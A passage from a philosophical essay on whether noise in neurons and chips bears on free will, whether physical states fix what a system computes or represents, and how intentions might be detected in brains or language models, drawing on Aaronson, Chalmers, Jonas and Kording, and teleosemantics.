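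The usual reply is that chance gives nobody control. Van Inwagen, though a libertarian himself, recognized how serious this problem is. If the universe returned 1,000 times to the moment before the woman's decision, she might take the first job 508 times and the second 492 times. Her reasons, her character and her effort to decide would be the same at the start of every run, so it is hard to see what she would contribute that a coin toss in her head would not. Robert Kane, another libertarian, answers that a torn person is trying to make both choices, so she succeeds at something she was trying to do whichever job she takes. That makes the outcome hers in one respect, but it doesn't give her control over which effort succeeds.

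Noise in the brain matters mainly to people who already accept the incompatibilist principle that free will requires some choices to be undetermined. For them, proof that undetermined events never change what a person chooses would be strong evidence against free will, but proof that they sometimes do would show only that one requirement had been met. A compatibilist can disregard small amounts of noise, though noise that often kept a person from acting on her reasons would count against her control.

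### Noise in nerve cells

Neurons are noisy. Thermal motion makes an ion channel flip between closed and open, and the voltage across the membrane changes how likely the channel is to be open but does not determine when it will open. An open sodium channel carries a current of roughly a picoampere for roughly a millisecond, or about 6,000 ions.

How much this matters depends on the number of channels. If *N* channels each have a probability *p* of being open, independently of one another, the number open at a given moment has

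*mean = Np, standard deviation = √(Np(1 − p))*

With 100 channels and *p* = 0.1, the mean number open is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so the current typically varies by 30 per cent. With 10,000 channels, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30, or 3 per cent. Channel noise therefore matters most in thin fibres and small patches of membrane, which have few channels, and in cells already close to firing.

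Synapses, the junctions at which one neuron signals to another, can be even noisier. A spike that arrives at a synapse may release a packet of transmitter molecules or nothing. Christina Allen and Charles Stevens reported in 1994 that at individual synapses in slices of hippocampus, more than half of the arriving spikes produced no response in the receiving cell. They checked whether spikes were failing to start or dying out where the nerve fibre branches, and whether the slices being colder than a living brain was to blame, and concluded that the main cause was the probabilistic release of transmitter. Some other synapses are far more reliable, and because a neuron may have thousands of synapses, many of the failures average out.

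Much of this variability never reaches the neuron's output. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into cortical neurons. When the current was steady, the spike times drifted apart between repetitions, but when it fluctuated as natural input does, they recurred to within a millisecond. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point out that a neuron usually fires only if enough input arrives within a short time, and that the effect of weaker input soon dies away. Many small differences in input therefore don't change what the next neuron receives. When a neuron is right at its threshold, however, one packet of transmitter may determine whether it fires. A circuit might be similarly balanced when a person is torn between options, though nobody has traced a human choice back to a single packet or channel.

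Biophysicists call these events random because their models predict only how often the events happen. The models leave out the individual water molecules that collide with a channel, and the measured frequencies could be exactly the same even if the motions of those molecules were determined.

### Noise in chips

Electrons in a circuit are in thermal motion too. On a node with capacitance *C*, the typical (root-mean-square) size of the resulting voltage noise is

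*V = √(kT/C)*

At 300 kelvin, *kT* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A node of 1 femtofarad, a plausible size in a modern logic circuit, therefore has about 2 millivolts of thermal noise, against a supply of around 0.7 volts. If the threshold between 0 and 1 is 0.35 volts, the noise must reach more than 170 times its typical size to flip a bit. A bell curve would put the probability of that at any given moment near 10⁻⁶⁴⁰⁰. This estimate is unreliable so far from the curve's centre, but in practice bits flip for other reasons, such as a hit from a cosmic-ray particle or a dip in the supply. Each logic gate also restores its output to nearly the full voltage of a 0 or a 1, which stops small errors from building up.

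Both living tissue and silicon are subject to thermal noise. By the same formula, a neuron with a membrane capacitance of 100 picofarads at body temperature has only about 6.5 microvolts of noise, roughly 300 times less than the chip's node. Neurons are noisy because thermal motion opens and closes single molecules, each of which controls a flow of thousands of ions. Engineers chose to make the energy stored on the chip's node large, about 60,000 times *kT*.

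Computers can choose otherwise. Many processors contain a circuit balanced between 0 and 1 so that thermal noise tips it one way or the other. Computers use the resulting bits for encryption, but a programmer could also use them to settle every close decision a program makes. If an undetermined event at the moment of choice were enough for free will, and if thermal noise is undetermined, this program would have free will. Few libertarians would accept that, and Balaguer doesn't have to, because the torn decisions in his account are conscious.

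### Random-looking records and deterministic rules

No record of random-looking behaviour, however long, can show by itself that the behaviour was undetermined. A simple rule from the mathematics of chaos shows why. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part of the result:

*x → 2x mod 1*

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Suppose an instrument measures only whether *x* is below one half, printing 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. The printout begins 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. These are the binary digits of 0.3, because doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. The digits of 0.3 soon settle into a repeating pattern, but those of almost all numbers never do.

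Now suppose that the starting value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The printout begins 1, 0, 1 exactly when the starting value lies between 5/8 and 6/8, which has a probability of 1/8. In general, each possible printout of *n* digits corresponds to an interval of width 2⁻ⁿ and so has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the same as each sequence of *n* tosses of a fair coin. The likelihood ratio between the rule and the coin is therefore exactly 1, and no statistical test of the printout can tell them apart. Yet under the rule, the starting value determines every digit. To predict 50 digits, an observer would need to know the starting value to 50 binary places. If the interval from 0 to 1 were a metre long, that would mean locating a point to within about the radius of a proton.

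The construction also works in reverse. If every toss that a truly random coin will ever produce is treated as a binary digit of one number, the deterministic doubling rule generates the same tosses with that number as its initial state. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl proved general results in both directions. For a wide class of random processes, some deterministic system gives the same probabilities for everything an observer could record. Many deterministic systems, when observed with instruments of limited precision, give the same probabilities as a random process. She calls such pairs observationally equivalent. The equivalence depends on assigning probabilities to the deterministic system's initial states, as the example did by making every starting value equally likely.

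To investigate whether variation is due to real chance, a researcher needs something besides the recording, such as a well-tested theory of the mechanism. If she found that calcium levels near a synapse predicted which spikes would release transmitter, she would know that some of the apparent chance had only reflected her ignorance of those levels. But some variation would always remain unexplained, and the recording alone would not show whether it was real chance.

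Physics has a better argument for real chance, based on Bell tests. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart, and each receives a random bit and must answer with a bit. They win if their answers match, except when both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. If each answer depends only on the player's own bit and instructions agreed beforehand, they can win for at most three of the four combinations of bits, or 75 per cent of the time. With a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in a way that classical physics cannot reproduce, they can win about 85 per cent of the time. Aaronson explains that, unless the particles communicate faster than light, the results of the measurements Alice and Bob might have made cannot all have been fixed in advance.

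Aaronson considers physical indeterminism about as settled as evolution. That seems a little strong, because a deterministic theory called Bohmian mechanics makes the same predictions as standard quantum theory. As Aaronson says, it does this by moving all the randomness to the beginning of time, much as a series of coin tosses can be encoded in a number chosen at the start, and it requires influences that act instantly across space. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft favours another way to save determinism, which is to suppose that the particles and the experimenters' choices of measurement were correlated from the start. Aaronson objects that once such conspiracies are allowed, determinism is consistent with any discovery.

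The conclusion of a Bell test depends on the distance between the two experimenters, Alice and Bob, as well as on their records. Nobody can run the same test on a decision, because the synapses in a brain constantly interact and there is no reason to think they share entangled pairs. So even if particles do behave randomly, whether that randomness ever changes a decision is a separate question about brains.

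### Unpredictability and states that nobody can copy

Aaronson doesn't think that quantum chance helps with free will. A physicist can state the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, and he considers a system with knowable probabilities as mechanistic as a clock. He reserves the word "freedom" for behaviour that outsiders cannot predict even in terms of probabilities, and calls this Knightian freedom, after an economist's term for uncertainty that nobody can reliably put a number on. The weather is chaotic but arguably lacks this freedom, because forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities for it. It rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which they give a 70 per cent chance. Aaronson tends to see Knightian unpredictability as necessary for free will, but not as the whole of it.

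A brain might be unpredictable in this way if its choices depended on microscopic quantum states, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give the standard proof. A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the squared sizes of α and β are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. Suppose that a machine copies |0⟩ to |00⟩ and |1⟩ to |11⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that the machine must act on each part of a superposition separately, so it produces

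*α|00⟩ + β|11⟩*

Two proper copies of the original would have been

*α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + βα|10⟩ + β²|11⟩*

These are the same only if α or β is zero, that is, only if there was no superposition to copy.

Aaronson adds a more speculative idea about where the freedom would come from. Many microscopic pasts are compatible with everything anyone could know about the age of the dinosaurs, and they differ only in details such as the state of a photon that struck a dinosaur's tail. A choice made today might help select which of these pasts was the real one. If so, the Consequence Argument is wrong to assume that no one can alter any part of the past. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of this view.

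He says the proposal would be false if outsiders could predict human brains as well, probabilistically, as they can predict a digital computer with a random-number generator. To test this, an experimenter would have to scan a person without harming her, seal a forecast of her choices in an envelope, and open it after she had chosen. Forecasts that stayed well calibrated across many kinds of choice, and that no further measurement could improve, would count heavily against Knightian freedom. Repeated failure to produce such forecasts would be only weak evidence for it, because scanning a living brain in enough detail may be impractical whether or not anyone has this freedom.

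Crude prediction of people's choices is already easy. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, using only patterns in their earlier presses, and it was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time. He puts the accuracy of the brain-scanner study by Soon and colleagues at around 60 per cent. Both results are compatible with his view, because he can accept that people are partly predictable and still ask whether the remaining errors have stable probabilities.

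His view suggests a possible difference between brains and chips. Engineers choose voltages for 0 and 1 that circuits can easily distinguish, so anyone with access to a computer's memory can copy it exactly. If human choices depend on quantum details, which no experiment has shown, nobody can copy a person in the same way.

### Quantum states and deliberation

Some theories give quantum mechanics a larger role than providing chance. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that microtubules, protein filaments inside cells, hold superpositions that spread across many neurons, and that each conscious moment occurs when such a superposition collapses. Neuroscientist Christof Koch and physicist Klaus Hepp argued against such ideas in *Nature* in 2006. Firing a spike and passing a signal across a synapse each involve thousands of ions or molecules in warm, wet tissue. Contact with their surroundings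 destroys any superposition, so at any moment a neuron either fires or does not. Max Tegmark had estimated in 2000 that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas the processes relevant to thought take a thousandth of a second or more.

It would count against Koch and Hepp if researchers found a superposition that lasted for milliseconds in a working neuron and showed that disrupting it changed the timing of the neuron's firing. But their objection applies to quantum computation in the brain, not to quantum chance. A Geiger counter is a classical device, but the timing of its clicks depends on radioactive decay. Transmitter release could depend on quantum events in the same way.

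Adlam and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if superpositions in the brain lasted for hours. They say an agent must build a model of its world, use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. They then ask whether a purely quantum system, one whose superpositions never collapse or leak into the surroundings, could do this. Building the model requires copying information from the environment, and comparing two actions requires a copy of the model for each. Quantum mechanics forbids both kinds of copying when the states are unknown.

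Imperfect copies are possible, but they get worse as their number grows. The best machine that makes *M* equally good copies of one unknown quantum bit achieves a fidelity of

*F = (2M + 1) / (3M)*

where 1 is a perfect copy and a random guess averages 1/2. Two copies have a fidelity of 5/6, ten have 0.7, and the limit is 2/3, so an agent that considered more options would have a poorer model of each. Adlam and colleagues also show that a supply of perfect copies would not solve the problem. A quantum rule that picks the better action when the comparison gives a clear verdict will, by linearity, apply a mixture of actions when the verdicts are in superposition. Their test circuits reached the desired state with an average fidelity of about 2/3.

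Their argument is convincing against the idea that an agent could be purely a quantum state. It depends on a definition of agency so demanding that a bacterium would probably fail it, and they say the argument is neutral about determinism. They mention that it also allows a hybrid, in which a person deliberates with ordinary copyable information and a quantum event determines the choice only at the end. This resembles Balaguer's torn decision. Kane wants chance to operate throughout the struggle to decide, but they ask how someone already in a superposition of intending A and intending B could stop to consider C.

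The copying argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to find freedom in uncopyable states. If nobody can copy some part of a brain's state, the person herself cannot use that part as a model when she compares her options. It might still influence her choice, but then the objection that chance gives no control applies again.

### Irruption theory

Irruption theory is an attempt to make purpose measurable. *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, by Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, starts from a test called the participation criterion. The test requires that measurement can in principle distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that is not, and that physiology does not already explain the difference in its own terms. The theory assumes that an agent's motivations affect her body, that no measurement can show how they do so, and that the physical state of her body therefore doesn't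 fully determine her behaviour. A physiologist would see an irruption, a burst of variability with no traceable source. The organism amplifies these bursts, and its organisation steers their effects towards its goal.

Froese and colleagues predict that a body will produce thermodynamic entropy faster when its behaviour has a purpose. This rate could be measured in joules per kelvin per second. *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, by Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, appears to be a later version of the argument. It instead proposes the entropy rate, which is the average amount of new information in each successive observation. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has a rate of 0.47 bits. The two quantities need not rise together, since an electric heater produces a lot of thermodynamic entropy in a perfectly predictable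 way.

An experimenter could test the prediction by comparing a man who reaches for a glass because he is thirsty with the same man making the same movement for no purpose of his own, with muscle activity, arousal and what he sees matched. If the entropy rate were no higher in the purposeful movement, the result would count against the theory. Khalighinejad and colleagues found that brain activity was more uniform before self-initiated actions, which looks unfavourable to the theory, but uniformity across trials is not the same as a low entropy rate within one. The theory also allows the organism's organisation to close down the possibilities that irruptions open up, so a fall in variability might fit it as well as a rise. Until its proponents specify when the rise should come and how large it should be, hardly any recording could refute it.

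A rise in the entropy rate would not be strong support either, because effort and attention might change the rate for ordinary physiological reasons. Froese and colleagues admit that the sources of an organism's entropy production are hard to separate. A rise also would not show that physiology leaves anything undetermined. The doubling rule is deterministic, yet its printout has an entropy rate of exactly 1 bit per step, the same as a fair coin's.

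Froese and colleagues claim that no theory on which living systems are fully deterministic could meet the participation criterion. That is true only because of the added requirement that physiology must not already explain the difference. A working thermostat behaves measurably differently from one with a broken sensor, and explaining that difference doesn't require indeterminism. A compatibilist who thinks that a person's purposes are states of her brain has no reason to accept the added requirement. Froese and colleagues also quote Schurger and three co-authors, who point out that anyone who wants the agent to be the source of an action has to explain why a noisy trigger belongs to the agent. Calling the noise an irruption attributes it to the agent but doesn't provide a way to distinguish it from other noise in her body.

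### Does noise separate living tissue from silicon?

Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, argue that AI as currently conceived cannot be a responsible agent, because only organisms harness chance in the right way. Their model is the immune system, which responds to an unfamiliar invader by greatly raising the mutation rate in one small region of the antibody genes. Only one of the resulting antibodies has to fit the invader well enough. They suggest that choices are made similarly, in that chance generates options and the organism compares them with the problem it faces.

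Their physical grounds for this are that neural processes are random at every functional level, from ion channels up to decision-making. They cite other researchers for this and give no figures for how much noise there is or how much of it affects a choice. They describe the link between noise and choice as speculation. They also deny that a programmer could make an agent by adding random numbers to an algorithm, because the machine would not have developed the randomness itself.

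If chance supplies the options and the person then selects among them, the objection that chance undermines control is weaker, because her reasons can still govern the selection. Mitchell defends a two-stage model of this kind, in which noise disrupts habitual patterns of activity in neural networks. He and Potter also hold that indeterminacy at the lowest physical level is necessary, though not sufficient, for an organism to be a cause in its own right. But the two-stage process itself doesn't seem to need indeterminacy, since options from a deterministic random-number generator would be just as new to the person and just as useful. And if her reasons then determine which option she selects, she still lacks the open alternatives that an incompatibilist requires at the moment of selection.

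Engineers have used the same scheme for decades in evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to candidate designs and keep those that score best. Noble and Noble would presumably object that a human designed the process, but immune cells didn't design their mutation mechanism either; they inherited it through natural selection. Where a mechanism came from may matter for responsibility, but measuring its noise will not reveal its history. Noble and Noble's comparison of life to poker instead of chess is also less helpful than it looks, since a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, partly by randomising its play. They could reply that poker has fixed rules and life often does not.

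An experiment could test their physical claim by replacing a neuron's own noise and seeing what changes. Alan Dorval and John White did this on a small scale in 2005, with neurons from the entorhinal cortex whose voltage oscillates just below the threshold for firing. They blocked one of the cells' sodium currents with a drug and had a computer inject a simulated current in its place. The oscillations returned only when the simulation included the random flicker of individual channels. This supports the view that cells use noise, and shows that a computer can supply it for this purpose. If the same were done across an animal's brain, and the animal stayed as inventive and successful as it was with its own noise, the claim that silicon lacks the right kind of randomness would lose most of its support. If the animal did equally well with no noise at all, the idea that choice depends on harnessing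 chance would also be in doubt.

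## Do circuit voltages settle what a system computes or represents?

An engineer who knew every voltage in a circuit exactly might still not know what the circuit computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) show this in *The indeterminacy of computation* with a gate that has two inputs and one output. The output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The last two columns below show two opposite ways of labelling the same voltages with 0s and 1s.

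| Input 1 (volts) | Input 2 (volts) | Output (volts) | High = 1, low = 0 | High = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0.2–0.7 | 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high counts as 1, it is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high counts as 0, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Each possible voltage reading is as probable under one description as under the other, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is no fact about which of the two functions the gate computes.

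The voltages still rule out many interpretations. Three of the four rows have the same output however the wires are relabelled, so the gate cannot be an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 in exactly two rows. Some gates do not have this ambiguity. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, even if the engineer swaps the labels on both wires. The voltage table is a scientific hypothesis about the gate, so no one can choose it to suit a favoured interpretation.

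Brains raise the same problem. Fresco and colleagues quote neuroscientists who describe cells in the primary visual cortex as adding up their inputs. But if two inputs stood for the logarithms of two numbers, a cell that added them would be multiplying those numbers, as a slide rule does, because log *a* + log *b* = log *ab*.

The wiring around a device can help settle what it computes. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses a device connected to two sensors and a mechanical arm. In one arrangement the arm moves if someone stimulates either sensor, and people would call the device an OR gate. In another the arm moves only if someone stimulates both, and they would call the same device an AND gate. The gate in the table could be used in either arrangement. If a stimulated sensor supplies a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm will move only when both sensors are stimulated.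 If both voltages are low instead, stimulating either sensor will move it. An investigator therefore has to look beyond the gate to find out which description better explains the behaviour, and Fresco and colleagues recommend the same for neurons.

### Can a wall run a word processor?

Hilary Putnam went much further in 1988, arguing that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

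The physical states of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 can be matched to those of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Gravity and radiation from outside keep disturbing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same microscopic state twice. If *s*₁ is the set of microscopic states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second, and so on up to *s*₇, we can define *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then goes through *abababa* over the seven minutes, which matches the automaton's ABABABA. The same method will match the rock to any other sequence of states.

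In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If he and Putnam are right, we learn nothing about the brain by discovering that it computes something, because a wall computes the same thing.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do. To implement an automaton whose rules say that A leads to B, a system must go to a state corresponding to B whenever it is in one corresponding to A, however it got there. A slightly warmer draught at 12:03 could have put the rock into a microscopic state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. If the rules also say that C leads to D, the system needs a physical state for C from which it *would* go to one for D, even if the automaton never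 enters C on a particular run. Putnam matched the rock only to a trace, the list of states in one run. Similarly, a computer running Wordstar would have shown a *j* if the typist had pressed that key instead of *k*, and nothing in the wall corresponds to that.

Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings easily meets the requirement for an automaton without inputs. One sequence of the automaton's states corresponds to the clock's successive readings at the first dial setting, and any states left over correspond to readings at other settings. Inputs make the requirement harder to meet, but an object can still meet it if it also keeps a record of every input it has received. Suppose one program always outputs 0, while another works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the answer. A machine that runs the first program and has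 a dial and an input record would also count as running the second, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers turns to automata whose states have several parts, as a computer's memory does. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each region must affect the others as the program requires. An object could meet these conditions trivially only if every region recorded the full history of all the regions. With three regions, the object would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, which no wall does.

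Chalmers admits that his account is unfinished. It still counts these impossibly large objects as implementations, and its rule about separate regions may exclude real computers that move data in memory. It also doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, because the gate would have produced the output voltage in the table whatever its inputs, and swapping the labels doesn't change that. Chalmers accepts that a system usually implements more than one automaton and that observers can choose which one to describe. But their choice doesn't make the description true, and most descriptions of a wall as a word processor are false.

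Searle anticipated such replies and thought they missed the point, because nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1 until someone interprets it. He seems right about the labels, but a computational description also includes a pattern of dependence among physical states, and an engineer can test for that pattern without labelling anything. A recording of one run, however detailed, still cannot establish the sort of computation Chalmers has in mind. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues against him that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of a program's run. The engineer therefore needs to change the inputs and put the system into states it would not otherwise have entered.

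Later accounts add further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a rock that warms in the morning sun, passing through temperatures *T*, *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3, which someone labels 0, 1, 0, 1. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini object that you can tell how far along the sequence the rock is from its temperature, but not from a 0 or a 1. They require each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as its label does.

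Another approach is the mechanistic account, on which only a system whose parts have the function of computing really computes. This account has the advantage of allowing for mistakes. If a calculator with a damaged circuit displays 5 for 2 + 2, then on a purely causal description it is correctly computing something other than addition. On the mechanistic account, it has made a mistake, because its function is to add. That function depends on what the engineers built the calculator to do, not on the voltages in the damaged circuit.

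### What neuroscientists' methods found in a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether recording from every part of a system, and then disabling the parts in turn, would reveal what each part does. Jonas and Kording chose a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a detailed simulation of the processor as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation could supply the voltage on every wire, but for most of their analyses they recorded when each of the 3,510 transistors switched on, because these events resemble a neuron's spikes.

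They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, and presumably only one game depended on a particular operation during start-up. A neuroscientist who found cells like these might wrongly conclude that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

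Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves, which show how often a cell fires for each value of some feature. They chose the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to it, some with a single smooth peak like that of many visual neurons. But they knew that the five transistors whose curves they showed were not directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the brightness changed from one stage of the game to the next.

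Some of the other methods were partly successful. One was a statistical test of whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method, which finds patterns shared by many transistors, picked out the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

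The experiment was narrow because the games only started up and nobody played them. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and they think the lesions would have revealed more if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was executing. Even so, the results are a good reason not to infer a part's function merely from what its activity correlates with or what stops working without it. The researchers could tell which results were misleading because they knew how the chip works, but nobody understands a brain that well.

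### What would make a state be about something?

An investigator might know exactly what a system computes without knowing what its states stand for. A program that adds 3 and 4 could be counting apples or votes. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) explains that cognitive scientists often posit entities inside a system that stand for, or are about, other things, many of them outside it. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, treat talk of representations as a useful way to predict behaviour, but anyone who thinks a state really is about something needs to say which facts make that true.

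One theory of content, which Dretske developed in 1981, is based on the idea that a signal carries information about whatever it reliably correlates with, as smoke carries information about fire. An experimenter can test for such a correlation fairly easily by recording a state and its surroundings many times and comparing how often the state occurs with and without a given feature.

A state can be about something and get it wrong, which is hard to explain by correlation alone. Suppose a cell in a frog's visual system fires when a fly passes, and the frog snaps at the fly. The cell also fires when an experimenter flicks a small pellet past, and the frog snaps again. It seems natural to say the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly. But the cell's activity correlates even better with "fly or pellet" than with "fly". If the cell is about whatever it correlates with best, its firing was accurate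 both times. This is a serious problem for the correlation account because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes, philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation.

Biological function might provide the missing standard. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, theories that explain content by biological function appeared in the mid-1980s in work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. On such a theory, the frog's cell represents flies if responding to flies is what helped the frog's ancestors, in which case its response to a pellet is an error.

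Dretske later gave learning a similar role. He held that a state acquires the function of indicating something when, through learning, it comes to control a movement *because* it indicates that thing. Nicholas Shea allows several sources of function, including natural selection, learning from feedback and a contribution to the organism's own survival. He also requires that the system be able to produce the outcome in varied circumstances, and that its states have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation.

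On these theories, the evidence has to include history. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact copy of the frog, every voltage in the copy would match the original's, but its cells would at first have no functions, since no ancestor and no learning put them there. No present measurement could tell the two frogs apart. In practice, such an accident is so improbable that a well-organised visual system is excellent evidence of natural selection, though it is much weaker evidence about *which* effects of a cell natural selection favoured. To find that out, an investigator might compare related species, or silence the cell and measure how much food the animal misses.

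Even complete knowledge of a system's history might not give a single answer. As PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* explains, the main objection to these theories is that functions are not determinate enough to settle content. One could equally say that the frog's ancestors survived by catching flies, by catching food, or by snapping at small dark moving things that were usually food.

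Millikan tries to narrow the choice by considering how later processes use the state. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* describes her example of bacteria that contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and orient the cell. The magnets correlate most directly with magnetic north, but following the field helps the bacteria only because, in the northern hemisphere, it also points down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water they need to avoid. On Millikan's view, the state therefore represents the direction of safe water.

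An experimenter would support such a claim by tracing what the state causes and finding out what has to be true for those effects to be useful. She could also use a bar magnet to lead the bacteria up into the oxygen, which would count as misrepresentation even though the magnetosomes still pointed along the local field. Some people will doubt that a bacterium has states about anything, and for them, use by a later process cannot be enough to make a state about something.

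### An edge-detecting neuron and a learned unit

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex fire when an edge with a certain orientation appears in one small part of the visual field. If one of them fires on 80 per cent of trials with a vertical edge and 10 per cent of trials without, its firing is evidence of a vertical edge, with a likelihood ratio of 8. But the boundary of an object, a shadow and a painted line can all produce the same step in brightness on the retina, so the recordings may not show which of these the neuron represents. Experimenters can also find correlations only with the features they test. Many of these neurons respond well to striped patterns, and a neuron, like the transistors in the microprocessor, may appear tuned to one feature because it responds to another.

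Evidence about the neuron's function has to come from evolution or the animal's early life. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported that in kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal stripes, most visual neurons preferred orientations close to the one the kittens had seen. So experience can affect the tuning, but a function theorist also needs to show that the tuning developed or persisted because it helped cats do something, such as tell objects apart.

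An experimenter can test whether the brain uses neurons' activity to represent a feature by stimulating the neurons and seeing whether the animal acts as if the feature were present. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated small clusters of motion-sensitive neurons while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The monkeys' judgments usually shifted towards the direction to which those neurons responded most strongly. A similar result for edges would be good evidence that later processes use the activity as a sign of an edge, though stimulating a single neuron might have too small an effect to detect.

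These theories can give different accounts of what a single spike represents, even though the voltage is the same. When the neuron fires at the edge of a shadow on a smooth wall, the spike is correct if it represents a step in brightness and mistaken if it represents the boundary of an object.

An artificial neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs usually learns some units that respond to edges. The activation of one unit is

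*y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b)*

where the *x*s are the brightness values of nine pixels in a 3-by-3 square, the *w*s are weights set by training, and *b* is a constant. Suppose *b* is 0 and the weights are −1 for the left column, 0 for the middle and 1 for the right. If the left column has brightness 0.2 and the right column 0.9, the activation is 3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 2.1. An evenly lit square gives 0, and so does an edge that is brighter on the left, because the sum is then negative.

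Correlation and use are both easier to study here than in a neuron. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate the unit's response to any image. To test use, a researcher can set the activation to 2.1 when the image has no edge and see whether the later layers respond as they normally do to an edge, or set it to 0 when there is an edge and see whether they respond as they normally do without one. Researchers run similar tests on language models, including on internal features that seem to represent words the model has not yet written.

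The weights do not reveal the unit's function, however. In each training step, a program changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors:

*new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)*

Here *L* measures the errors, *∂L/∂w* is how fast they grow as the weight increases, and *η* sets the size of the step. If training produced the edge-detecting weights because they helped the network classify objects, a theorist who accepts learned functions can say that the unit's function is to detect edges. To check whether training did this, a researcher would need the training data and copies of the network saved during training. If a programmer had instead typed in the same nine weights by hand, any function would come from her purposes. The weights could also have occurred by chance in an untrained network, where the unit would respond to edges without having the function of detecting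 them.

Even a full record of training might not show whether the unit is about edges in the image or boundaries in the world, because the network receives only pixels. The answer may depend on the task. Engineers often reuse layers from a trained network in a new one. If they moved the unit from a network that recognises animals to one that checks printed pages for smudges, later processes would use it to find the edges of ink, though its nine weights were unchanged.

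## Can an intention be detected inside a brain or a language model?

A state can be about an action without being an intention to perform it. A woman carrying a tray of glasses may fear that she will drop it, expect to drop it, or intend to drop it as a prank. All three states are about the same event, but only the intention settles her on bringing it about. To detect an intention, an investigator therefore needs evidence about what a state does as well as what it is about. Three tests can supply this evidence, each harder to pass than the one before:

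- *Prediction.* The state predicts what the system will do.
- *Intervention.* Changing the state changes the action in the way its content would lead one to expect.
- *Flexibility.* The state responds to reasons, and it lasts while the means of carrying it out change.

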